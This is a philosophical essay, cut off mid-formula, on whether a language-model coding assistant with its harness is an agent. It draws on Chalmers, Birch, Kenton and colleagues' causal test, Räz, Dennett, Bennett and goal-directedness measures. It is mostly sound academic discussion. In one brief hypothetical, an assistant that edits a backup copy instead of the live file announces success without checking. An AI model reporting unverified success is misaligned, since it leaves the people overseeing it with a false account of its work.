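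A single forward pass computes something, but it ends after one token, and the call that edits the file may need fifty. Congdon nevertheless thinks any unit larger than a forward pass may be an illusion of continuity. Each token results from the preceding text and the weights that produced it, and in principle an engineer could switch between two companies' models at every token. Congdon expects the answer would still be coherent, though he had not tried it.

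If he is right about that, coherence does not require a single set of weights. This does not show that the forward pass is the actor, because an edit is spread over many passes, and whatever performs it has to include what connects them. Similarly, a person's typing is a series of short events, each of which depends on the state the previous ones left, and we do not attribute the edit to the last fifth of a second of typing.

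### The conversation as the actor

In a conversation, the connection is mainly the text. Chalmers considers four things that a user might be talking to: the model, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" and a thread. He rules out the hardware because one machine handles many users' conversations and a conversation can move between machines without anyone noticing. A virtual instance is one running copy of the model, which different machines may implement at different times. The virtual instance also fails, because a company can switch models mid-conversation and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

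He settles on the thread. By the definition Congdon quotes, one instance is the successor of another if it receives the other's conversational history as its context. A thread is a series of instances, each taken only for the time it handles one step of the conversation, and each the successor of the one before. This relation works roughly like memory. The example has 1,000 threads, however many machines are involved.

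Chalmers calls what the user talks to a quasi-agent. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whether or not it has any mental states. This standard is deliberately low, so even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Chalmers's answer, the thread, therefore identifies which thing we should be asking about but leaves open whether that thing is an agent in any of the stricter senses.

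The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything lasts through a conversation in the way users imagine. In a 2025 passage quoted in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026), he imagines one step of a conversation taking place in a data centre in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas. Many models also have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends different inputs through different parts of the network. Birch compares this to seeing a new doctor at each appointment. The patient has not had the same doctor throughout, even if each doctor hands a full transcript to the next.

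The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* replies with Chalmers's example of the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Many machines implement the cart, but it is still one cart that keeps its contents and that the customer can use. The essay also argues that the comparison with doctors is unfair. Two doctors have different brains and lives, and the transcript is a small part of what shapes their thinking, whereas two copies of a model have the same weights and receive only the text. Similarly, Keeling and Street argue that if the second doctor were an exact functional duplicate of the first, with the same memories and dispositions, it would be plausible to call them psychologically continuous.

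The essay also quotes Birch's argument that the internal state at one step leaves much of the next undetermined, since sampling may select any of several tokens. The essay responds with the example of a person who lists five things to do, gives each a probability and commits to whichever one a random draw selects. If the draw selects a walk that had a 10% chance, the person who walks is still the person who wrote the list. The example is persuasive about randomness, but it assumes that one person is there throughout, which Birch disputes in the case of the model.

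Birch and his critics are arguing about personal identity, but an actor may need less than that. Editing a file requires keeping track of what the programmer asked for, which lines have already been read and whether the last attempt failed. The text of the conversation contains this information, even if each step runs on a machine in a different city. Servers also usually store intermediate results from earlier passes and reuse them to save time, but a new machine could recompute the same results from the text, apart from rounding errors.

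Threads can be hard to count. Congdon notes that some versions of GPT-5 send easy and difficult messages to different models, and he treats these as two threads in one conversation. But the definition he quotes does not require successive instances to run the same model, so by that definition there seems to be only one thread. Branching is a more serious problem. Many chat programs let users go back, change a message and continue from there, while keeping the old version. If all 1,000 users did this once, there would be 2,000 continuations, and each user's two continuations would share a beginning. We could say either that there were 2,000 threads all along or that 1,000 threads split. Either convention would work, but human beings don't split in this way, and we have no ordinary rule for applying "the same actor" to cases where something does.

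### The character

A user who names the assistant Aura and talks to it for weeks thinks of Aura as a character with a certain manner and apparent aims, not as a series of computing steps. Birch compares such characters to Frodo Baggins. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* objects to this comparison because Frodo cannot answer anybody, whereas a language model's output responds to what the user wrote.

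Keeling and Street argue that these characters exist and have mental states, but remain neutral on whether they are conscious. They think Birch looks for the character in the wrong place. In their view, it arises between user and model, rather than inside any model, as each predicts what the other will do and makes its own behaviour predictable. They rely on Daniel Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than a list of every element. For example, John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A "glider" is a shape that travels across the grid, and one can predict where it will be without calculating every cell.

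Keeling and Street test the idea on a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. One can predict much of the game by attributing wishes to the Queen and the Bard, but Keeling and Street do not count these characters as having minds, because an explanation with two minds, Roberta's and Callum's, is simpler and more robust than one with four. They reject the corresponding explanations for conversations with language models, on which the user is only pretending, or the model has a mind and plays a character that has none. They argue only that their view is plausible and do not try to prove that Dennett's account of mental states is correct.

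If a model were like Callum, its outputs would show the same preferences whatever character it portrayed, and one could predict them better by referring to the model than to the character. Congdon thinks few preferences hold across an entire model, though he mentions some that seem to, such as support for animal welfare in Anthropic's Claude models. He also points out that a user can easily replace one character with another. Telling the model to behave like a villain may immediately reverse its apparent beliefs, and telling it to act as a Python interpreter leaves hardly any character.

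This makes the character a weak candidate for the editor of the file, because it would cease to exist when someone asked for plain code, while the edits could continue without it. Keeling and Street's account also complicates the boundary condition. If the character exists partly in the programmer's modelling and replies, then the programmer both helps sustain the actor and is part of the environment it acts on. It is unclear, too, how many characters there are. If the developers have trained the model to portray one default assistant, one could count a single character that appears 1,000 times or 1,000 very similar ones.

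### The model with its harness

In their chapter on cognition, van Duijn and colleagues discuss what they call the unit of analysis. A model may have an ability within a harness that it lacks on its own. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards, models failed to coordinate until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking, after which they played reasonably well. Whether "the model" can coordinate therefore depends on whether the term means the model alone or the model with its harness.

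They connect this with the theory of extended cognition, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. It holds that a notebook a person reliably consults can play the same part as biological memory and should count as part of the thinking system. In a bare model, the text it can receive at one time serves as working memory, and the weights hold long-term knowledge. The records a harness keeps are something like the notebook. A harness can also store a map or run a simulation, so the system can have knowledge of its surroundings that the model's activations do not contain.

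In the port number example, the system is the smallest candidate that includes everything needed to turn the request into a changed file. It lasts through several attempts, and what it has stored can outlast the conversation. To prevent the edit, a programmer would have to stop the system, since deleting one copy of the weights would not be enough if the harness could call another.

Where the actor ends is still partly a matter of choice. Suppose the assistant keeps a file of notes on the same disk as the settings file, and can read and write both. We would be inclined to count the notes as part of its memory and the settings as part of its environment, although the disk stores them in the same way. As with Bohr's stick, the difference is in how they are used. The harness uses the notes to decide what to do, while the task is about the settings. If another program began to rewrite the notes,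 or if the assistant relied on the settings file to remember its progress, we would draw the line elsewhere.

The number of such systems depends on how engineers have arranged them. If each of 1,000 sessions has its own records, there are 1,000 systems. If a company's fifty programmers share one store of notes, it may make more sense to count one system with fifty conversations. Counting these systems is no harder than counting a firm's departments, and one can do it by looking at which parts exchange information and rely on the same records.

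There is less evidence about these systems than about bare models. Van Duijn and colleagues sort the research on understanding, knowledge of the world, reasoning about other minds, self-knowledge and consciousness, and find little on any of these topics for models that have a harness and are interacting. A result about a bare model may not hold for the same model with a harness, because the harness can supply a missing ability or introduce a new source of error.

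### The model with people

A programmer made the request that the harness acted on, and a company trained the model and decided which tools it could use. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency belongs to relations between people and things, and that it is a mistake to look for it inside any individual, whether a person or a machine. They also argue that agency cannot be separated from accountability, by which they mean having to answer to others for one's actions.

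Timaite and Castelle take their account from the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling behaviour, designing it for a purpose and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame, having a right to act and having a duty to act. Different parties can hold different parts of agency. They compare someone who walks, someone who drives a car, and someone behind the wheel of a self-driving car that a corporation designed. In the last case, the person has less control, and it is much less obvious who should answer for an accident.

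Timaite and Castelle then compared six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control and purposeful behaviour. Five treated agency purely as a property of an individual and left out accountability. The sixth, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included obligations towards other agents and the anticipation of their behaviour. Timaite and Castelle think that later work on language models repeats the omission when it describes systems as having "increasing agency". They are also concerned that such language could let a company escape blame by presenting its product as the agent responsible.

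They ask whether users would praise or blame an AI agent, whether it could really answer for what it did, and whether anyone would give it a gift and hope for one in return. They expect most readers to find at least one of these ideas absurd, and conclude that current systems have little or no agency in the relational sense. One of their reasons is that blame has no effect on a model that does not keep learning. This is true of fixed weights, but a harness can record a correction and supply it in later sessions, so the reason applies less to the model and harness together.

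Their argument counts against the assumption that a single component must have all the features of agency. The programmer had the purpose, the model produced the call, and her employer may have to answer to customers if the server goes down. But the larger unit is harder to treat as an actor because it has no natural limit. If it includes the company that trained the model, it might also include the people who wrote the training text, and then all 1,000 edits would have nearly the same actor.

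It also does not follow that whatever acts must answer for the act. When a two-year-old knocks over a glass in a café, the parents apologise and pay, but the child knocked it over. Barandiaran and colleagues' bacterium swims towards food without being accountable to anyone. Timaite and Castelle could reply that the bacterium has flexibility but lacks agency in their fuller sense, in which case the disagreement is partly about the word "agency". Under the minimal definition, we can ask who controlled the edit separately from who should answer for it, and the answers may differ even when the edit is as small as changing a port number.

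## Whether a network is the source of what it does

Even if the model and its harness together have a boundary, they may not be the source of the edit. The source condition separates a bird that flaps its wings from a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. Both events have causes inside and outside, so the location of the cause doesn't distinguish them. A gunshot can make a bird flap, and the way a wall falls depends partly on its material, since brick crumbles where steel would bend.

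Unlike the wall's movement, the bird's depends on what it achieves. A bird carrying a fish beats its wings harder because its usual stroke no longer keeps it in the air. The wall falls the same way whether it lands on an empty lot or a parked car.

### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) formally defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does qualify, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

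Kenton and colleagues offer this as a definition of agents in general, and it involves something like a goal as well as a source. It is relevant to the source condition because a system that meets the definition acts in a way that depends on what its actions would bring about, so it does more than transmit outside influences.

In the series of posts *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues explain the idea with the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. An ordinary causal graph has two variables, whether the sprinkler is on (S) and how green the grass is (G), with an arrow from S to G. The graph would look the same if a timer ran the sprinkler. To tell the two cases apart, they add a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable, representing the rule that sets that ordinary variable's value. The rule for S is the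 watering policy (P), and the rule for G is how the grass responds to water (R).

```
S → G    watering affects how green the grass is
P → S    the policy determines whether the sprinkler is on
R → G    the type of grass determines what the water does for it
R → P    Mr Jones changes his policy if the type of grass changes
```

Only the last arrow distinguishes Mr Jones from the timer. To test for it, an experimenter could replace the lawn with grass that needs less water, give Mr Jones time to notice, and see whether he waters less. Changing the grass on a single day would not be enough. If a neighbour secretly painted the lawn green one night, G would change but R would not, and Mr Jones would have no chance to adapt his policy.

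### What the algorithms return

Kenton and colleagues describe an algorithm that takes the results of such experiments for every pair of variables. The experimenter holds all the other variables, Y, at fixed values y, and sets one variable W first to w and then to w′. The algorithm draws an arrow from W to V if

```
P(V | do(Y = y, W = w)) ≠ P(V | do(Y = y, W = w′))
```

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the values and does not merely observe them.

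Further experiments separate what a system pursues for its own sake from what it uses as a means. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse reaches the side it chooses with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The mouse would change its policy if the cheese were usually on the left, or if the ice usually made it slip to the opposite side. If the experimenter instead gave it cheese wherever it landed, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice. Its position therefore mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

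The mouse's response to the cheese passes this check because it does not depend on anything the cheese leads to. The second check is that the response should disappear if the mouse's choice no longer affects where the mouse lands, since no choice would then help. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanism variables terminal if it passes both checks.

A second algorithm uses the terminal arrows to find agents. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility (something a decision serves) if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. It assigns decisions and utilities connected by these arrows to the same agent. In the garden, the sprinkler would be Mr Jones's decision and the greenness of the grass his utility. If a timer ran the sprinkler, there would be no terminal arrow, and the algorithm would return a causal graph without an agent.

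Kenton and colleagues prove that the result is correct under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent always chooses optimally, but people don't always do so. If Mr Jones waters every Saturday out of habit, whether or not the grass needs it, he fails the test, but most of us would still say that he waters the lawn.

### A network whose payoffs change

Suppose engineers train a small network to choose between left and right. Going left earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and going right earns it with probability 0.1. By the end of training, the network almost always goes left. The engineers then swap the two probabilities.

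If the weights are frozen, the network keeps going left and its average reward falls from about 0.9 to about 0.1. It receives no signal that the payoffs have changed, and such a signal would change nothing in it, so it fails the test. Kenton and colleagues say that most policies produced by reinforcement learning also fail, because they would change only if someone retrained them.

Now suppose that training continues after the swap. Let π be the probability that the network goes left, and let a single weight θ determine it by π = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A common training rule shifts θ, on average, in proportion to

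```
(r_left − r_right) × π × (1 − π)
```

where r_left and r_right are the average rewards for the two choices. Their difference is 0.8 before the swap and −0.8 after it, so the rule that pushed the network left now pushes it right. The change is slow at first. When π is 0.99, the average push is only about 0.008, compared with 0.2 when π is 0.5, because a network that nearly always goes left seldom discovers that right has become better. But it does eventually switch, so the network together with its training process passes.

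A harness could also offer the same choice to a language model and add each result to the model's next input. Suppose a good reasoner is 99% sure that left is still the better choice. A loss on the left is nine times as likely if the payoffs have been swapped, so each loss divides the odds in favour of left by nine. The odds go from 99 to 1 down to 11 to 1, then to about 1.2 to 1. After a third loss in a row they favour right by about 7 to 1, and the reasoner would switch. A model that responded in roughly this way would pass without any change to its weights. MacDermott and colleagues note that people can teach language models some things in the prompt, but they don't report an experiment, and a particular model might well keep going left.

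A program can pass the test with only one rule, which is to repeat its last choice after a reward and switch after a miss. It goes left 90% of the time before the swap and settles into going right 90% of the time afterwards.

| System | Behaviour after the swap | Average reward before | Average reward in the long run after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with frozen weights | Keeps going left | About 0.9 | About 0.1 | Fails |
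| Network with its training process | Shifts gradually to the right | About 0.9 | About 0.9 | Passes |
| Language model that sees its results | May switch after a few losses | Up to 0.9 | Up to 0.9 | Passes if it switches |
| One-rule program | Mostly goes right | 0.82 | 0.82 | Passes |

### Where the agent is in each case

The frozen network's failure suggests that if there is an agent, it includes more than the network. Kenton and colleagues treat the rewired thermostat the same way. It does not adapt by itself, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

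For a trained network, this means that if training ended in March and the network goes left in October, the only process that ever responded to the payoffs finished months earlier. Training explains why the network goes left, but it is strange to credit training with the move in October, like saying that the person who designed a clock strikes the hour.

Tom Everitt, who co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, compared the thermostat to a spinal reflex in the discussion of zac_kenton's (2022) forum post of the same title, which summarised the paper. The reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. Everitt contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which adapt by themselves and do not merely inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. Humans are proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He described these thoughts as half-developed,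 but by his distinction the frozen network belongs with the reflex.

A language model that changes its actions during use when their effects change is closer to a proper agent, although the weights alone do not adapt. If the harness stopped adding results to the input, the model could not detect that the effects had changed. The model passes the test only together with its record of results, whether the two are treated as a conversation or as part of a larger system. In the file case, suppose the editing tool started writing to a backup copy, so that edits no longer changed the port. An assistant would pass if it saw the server still using 8080 and looked for the live file. With the same weights but no report from the server, it would announce success and stop.

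Whether the model's policy changed depends on what "policy" means. Ryan Carey, commenting on the forum post, asked what counts as a policy in a physical system and doubted that the question has an objectively right answer. If a policy is a rule that covers every possible history, then a model with fixed weights never changes its policy, because the same input always gives the same probabilities. Neither does the one-rule program, nor would a person if physical law fixed how she would respond to every history she might have. The definition is useful only if "policy" means what a system tends to do given what has happened so far. Kenton and colleagues use the word this way for a program that repeatedly chooses between options, since they let its policy in the second round depend on the result of the first.

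### Behaviour that training put there

Even if a network can adapt, a sceptic may still think it is no more the source of its outputs than the wall is of its fall. Training produced the way the network responds, including any ability to adapt, and people designed the training.

Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that a system comes to own the mechanism behind its behaviour by learning, and that nothing can be an agent without learning. He uses a simple learning program called projective simulation. In one game, an attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the program has to move the same way to block it. At first the program moves either way with probability 0.5. Each successful block strengthens the connection between the arrow shown and the move the program made.

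Räz does not count the program's first moves as actions, because the designers' choices and a random generator fully explain them. After many rounds, the probabilities of its moves come from its own successes and failures, not from the designers or chance. He thinks the moves are in this sense up to the program and are very rudimentary actions. In the simulations he discusses, the arrows reverse their meaning after 250 rounds. One version of the program falls from a success rate of over 90% to under 10%, then relearns and returns to its earlier level. A program with the original answers built in falls from 100% to zero and stays there.

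Räz also considers a program that changes its move after a miss, much like the one in the last row of the table. It handles the reversal well, but he denies it even rudimentary agency because its designers decided in advance how it would respond to every history. His standard is therefore stricter than that of Kenton and colleagues, since a system must adapt through a mechanism that it acquired and that can still change.

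Trained networks meet this standard only in part. Their designers did not decide in advance how they would answer each input. But Räz's program learned from the consequences of its own moves, and a language model does not do this during pretraining. His argument is stronger for networks that have also learned from ratings of their own outputs. Frozen weights also cannot change during use, although requiring such change may be too strict. Someone whose brain injury prevents her from forming lasting memories still acts when she makes tea the way she learned as a child.

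Learning may not be necessary for agency. If it were, a newborn baby would not be an agent, which Räz accepts, and neither would a bacterium that swims towards food by an inherited mechanism, which Barandiaran and colleagues treat as a clear case of agency. But a much weaker claim is enough to answer the sceptic, namely that something shaped by outside causes can still act. Parents, teachers and natural selection shaped the way people respond to things, and we do not conclude that people never act. The comparison with the wall is also incomplete, because the wrecking ball moves the wall once, whereas training leaves a network with a way of responding to inputs that nobody had thought of at the time.

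### Running only when prompted

The philosopher Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), points out that ChatGPT does not generate a text without a prompt. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, whose account van Lier criticises, define an agent as a system that initiates a change in its environment, and contrast it with a patient, which is at least initially acted on or responds. Read strictly, their definition seems to make a model that only answers prompts a patient, even though Floridi calls such models agents. The definition also makes an earthquake an agent, which is partly why van Lier rejects it.

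A system can be the source of its response even if it needs a trigger. A doctor who treats only the patients who come to her surgery is still the one who treats them. Barandiaran and colleagues require only that an agent sometimes be able to modulate its interaction, and in extreme cases it may only be able to halt it. The causal test does not depend on who starts the interaction either. We can give a system the same prompt in two worlds where its actions have different effects, and see whether its behaviour differs.

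Some prompts determine more of the output than others. "Change the port from 8080 to 9090" specifies nearly the whole edit. "Find out why the server is unreachable and fix it" may lead to the same edit, but something other than the prompt then has to determine the file, line and number. Van Lier makes the related point that relatively simple prompts can lead to very complex output, and takes this as a sign that systems may soon be agents in the sense philosophers use.

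A person also does not have to supply each prompt. In the file case, the harness supplies every input after the first, and a scheduler could supply the first one at six every morning. Someone had to set the schedule, but this is the earlier objection that people designed the system.

The objection is more serious for anyone who thinks agency comes from self-maintenance. Between meals, a bacterium keeps repairing itself and pumping ions across its membrane, and it dies if it stops. A language model between prompts is a set of stored numbers that stays intact without doing anything. This is a real difference from living agents, but it concerns what the system needs to keep existing, not whether it is the source of an edit while it runs.

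### Acting only together with people

Van Lier's main argument is that language models do not act successfully on their own. A user has to know which prompts will work, recognise whether the text makes sense and correct it if it does not. The user and the model therefore produce a meaningful text together, and the user's part takes intelligence. Van Lier is replying to Floridi, who had claimed that language models have "liberated agency from intelligence" because they act successfully without understanding anything.

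On this view, if producing the text is an act, the agent is a collaborative one made up of the model and the human. Van Lier takes the idea from Sven Nyholm, who applies it to automated cars and weapons systems that operate under human supervision. The model counts as an agent only in the sense that it is part of this larger agent, and it is neither autonomous nor independent.

This is a good reply to Floridi, because a practice that depends on intelligent users does not work without intelligence. It is a weaker reason to deny that the model is the source of anything. A surgeon and an anaesthetist need each other to perform an operation, but each still does particular parts of it. Van Lier also limits the claim to the models of the time. When a coding assistant runs the program it has changed, reads the error message and tries another edit, the system does some of the checking and correcting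 that Van Lier assigns to the user.

The causal test can show whether the adaptation comes from the programmer or from the model and its harness. We keep the programmer's request fixed and change what the edits do, as in the case of the backup copy. If the assistant keeps editing the wrong file until the programmer notices and writes a new prompt, the adaptation comes from her. If it finds the live file without a new prompt, at least some of the adaptation comes from the model and its harness. In most real work, it will probably come from both sources.

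The algorithm itself is less helpful here. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a human and a robot that both make decisions and share a goal, and it assigns all the decisions to one agent. They regard this as a mistake, because there are two agents, and hope that later work will separate agents with the same utility. The algorithm merges the two because their goals coincide, and would do so even if neither supervised the other. Its result therefore doesn't show that the human and robot form a collaborative agent, though someone who shares van Lier's view might think it does.

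### The choice of variables

Kenton and colleagues warn that whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility depends on which other variables are in the graph. Their example includes a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's reading is correct.

| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
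| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

They do not think any of these results is unreasonable. In the second graph, for example, somebody did decide to produce that kind of thermometer, even though the graph leaves out the blueprint they used.

The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the graph is. Some reinforcement learning programs have one part that chooses actions and another that estimates how good each action is. A detailed graph of such a program contains two agents, while a coarser graph contains one. In the forum discussion, zac_kenton expected that the level of detail would usually not affect whether a graph contains any agents, but had no results to support this.

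*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives an example with the same causal structure as the mouse's, in which the algorithm finds an agent if the graph includes mechanism variables and none if it leaves them out, although the two graphs represent essentially the same causal model. When Carey raised a similar worry, Everitt answered that repetition can show which variables are mechanisms, because a policy carries over from one round to the next. This works for the network that chooses left or right many times. But the programmer's file changes only once, so someone has to decide which other edits would count as further rounds.

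MacDermott and colleagues add that Mr Jones would have no agency relative to their graph if his sprinkler broke, although he could still walk around his garden. Similarly, an engineer whose graph includes only the frozen network and the payoffs will find no agent, while a colleague whose graph also includes the training process will find one, even if neither has made a mistake.

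## How goal-directed behaviour is defined and measured

The file edit is consistent with several goals. The programmer asked for port 9090 and the file now contains 9090, so the most obvious goal is to set that port. But the same edit would also have served the goal of making the server reachable, pleasing the programmer, removing every 8 from the line, or making exactly that edit and nothing else. To apply the goal condition to a network, we need a way to decide which of these goals, if any, its behaviour supports.

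### Why any behaviour fits some goal

The same problem comes up in inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain a system's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, a reward of zero for everything always fits, because every policy then does equally well and is therefore optimal.

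A reward can also fit observed behaviour too closely to help with prediction. When a rock rolls down a hill, we can say that it wanted to follow the exact path it took. If that path has a reward of 1 and any other has a reward of 0, the rock behaves optimally. But this goal only repeats what we saw, so it would not help us predict where the rock would stop if someone released it a metre to the left.

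Ng and Russell dealt with the zero reward by choosing a reward under which the system's actions are better than the alternatives by as much as possible, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). Their method limits how large rewards can be and can favour rewards that are zero in most places. A reward of zero everywhere scores badly because it gives no action an advantage. But the method assumes that the system is pursuing something, so it cannot show whether a rock has a goal.

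### Goals as a means of prediction

Dennett asks whether attributing a goal to a system helps us predict what it does. He distinguishes three ways of making predictions. With the physical stance, we calculate what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. With the design stance, we assume that it will do what its makers built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing what is inside. With the intentional stance, we work out what the system ought to believe and want, given its position, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires.

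In *True Believers*, Dennett compared two opposing views of belief. One holds that having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about what is inside a person, and the other that it is like having style or talent, which is a matter of interpretation. Dennett drew on both, holding that beliefs are objective but that one can discern them only by using the intentional stance and confirm them only by seeing how well that stance predicts behaviour.

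Dennett illustrated this with a Martian who can predict every human movement from physics but has never thought of people as having beliefs. An Earthling overhears a woman on the phone asking her husband to buy wine on his way home with his boss, and predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating the car's path through every turn, and the Earthling's success looks miraculous to the Martian. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett as saying that beliefs, desires and intentions describe real patterns in human affairs, and that these patterns persist despite physical disturbances. If a road is closed, for example, the husband takes another one and the wine still arrives.

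By this standard the rock has no goal, because saying that it wants to roll adds nothing to what physics predicts. The thermostat is a borderline case. Dennett was willing to say that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but he added that these beliefs have very little content, since someone could connect the same mechanism to a water tank or a train and it would regulate the water level or the speed instead. The more ways the thermostat has to detect and change temperature, the fewer of these reinterpretations remain possible.

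In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) proposed a unity condition, which allows us to explain behaviour by beliefs and wants only if this unites episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common. Suppose a sea animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus and one kind of movement cover everything it does, so saying that it wants food explains nothing further. A thermostat fails the condition for the same reason, which supports the view many people hold that it is wrong to attribute beliefs to it.

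Suppose an animal gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. The situations have nothing in common except that the animal can do something in them to get food, and its movements have nothing in common except that they tend to get it food. We can't describe this pattern without mentioning food, which justifies saying that the animal wants it. We can also make predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow". Bennett allows for mistakes by requiring only that each situation resemble ones in which food is available, so an animal that snaps at a piece of bark blown past by the wind may still be after flies.

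The unity condition also helps to identify the goal. When a monkey gives an alarm call, it might want the others to believe that a leopard is near, or it might only want them to climb a tree. To distinguish these, Bennett looks for cases where the call gets the others to do something other than climb a tree that also makes sense when a leopard is near.

Bennett says his condition has nothing to do with the difference between animals and artefacts, so we can apply it to the coding assistant. A program that replaces X with Y whenever it receives the words "change X to Y" does not meet the condition. But an assistant might edit a settings file on one machine, change a start-up script on another and restart a stuck process on a third. The assistant meets the condition if these actions have nothing in common except that each makes the server respond on the requested port.

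### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison between stances into a calculation. An observer watches a system's actions and considers two families of hypotheses. A device hypothesis is a rule that leads directly from what the system has sensed and done to what it does next. An agent hypothesis consists of a goal and the assumption that the system usually picks the best action for reaching it. Each family gives the observed actions a probability, averaged over all its members. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

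```
P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]
```

where all the probabilities take the system's observations as given.

Averaging over goals deals with those that fit too closely. An observer who allows the goal of following the rock's exact path must also allow a similar goal for every other path. Each goal then gets only a tiny share of the initial probability, so the goals together predict the actual path badly.

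Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device hypotheses, the triangle's next move depends on what is in front of it (six possibilities) and its last move (four). That makes 24 combinations and 4²⁴ deterministic rules, or about 280 trillion. The agent hypotheses cover only four possible goals, one for each balloon. Both families allow for some errors. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each family assigned to the moves, so a lower number means a better explanation.

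| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
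| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

A difference of 6.85, as for the magenta balloon, means that the moves were about 940 times as probable under the agent family as under the device family. The slow trip to the blue balloon shows that an inefficient system can still count as an agent, because a device would be unlikely to get there at all.

Some of the results depend on which hypotheses the observer allows. For the triangle that switched balloons, the agent score of 30.30 comes from a version in which goals can change. If the agent had to keep one goal throughout, the score was 92.14 and the device explanation won. Avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the method could not describe the triangle that turned at walls as wanting to avoid them. For the random moves, the method gave a probability of 0.92 that the triangle was a device, but only because it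 has no third option. Assigning each move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, better than either the agent or the device explanation.

Orseau and colleagues also discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play at a high level by reacting to the current position, without looking ahead. Describing it as a device would mean listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. They therefore think there can be strong reason to take the intentional stance towards a purely reactive system. With frozen weights, the same network would fail the causal test of Kenton and colleagues. A goal can summarise a network's behaviour well under the usual rules even if the network would not adapt to new ones.

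The answer also depends on how the observer measures simplicity. The observer could give every possible program a prior probability that halves with each extra bit of length. Some device programs contain a general planner, which takes any goal and works out the best action. We can therefore describe anything as a device if we can describe it as an agent, using a fixed number of extra bits for the planner. The agent explanation's advantage can't exceed what those extra bits give it, however long we watch.

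Another option is to penalise programs that take a long time to run. Planning is slow, so this heavily penalises devices with a planner. But the agent hypotheses are not penalised for planning, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. They accept that the result is a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge, which raises the separate question of whether the attribution is circular.

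### Scoring a goal against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives a score instead of a probability. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than chance does. Let s be the situation, d an action, n the number of actions available and U the payoff from the goal. For a single decision, a system that pursues U with reliability β should choose action d with probability

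```
π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])
```

and the score is

```
MEG = max over β of E[ log₂ π_β(d | s) − log₂(1/n) ]
```

The E in the score is an average over the situations the system meets and what it actually does in them. When β is 0, the predicted behaviour is random. As β grows, the prediction gets closer to always choosing the best action. For each level of success, π_β is the most random policy that achieves it, so using it assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and competence. When the system makes several decisions, we add up the terms for each one, and π_β also takes later payoffs into account.

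Suppose there are two actions, one earns 1 and the other 0, and the system can see which is which. If it takes the rewarded action 90% of the time, the best prediction is also 90%, which requires β = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The score is then

```
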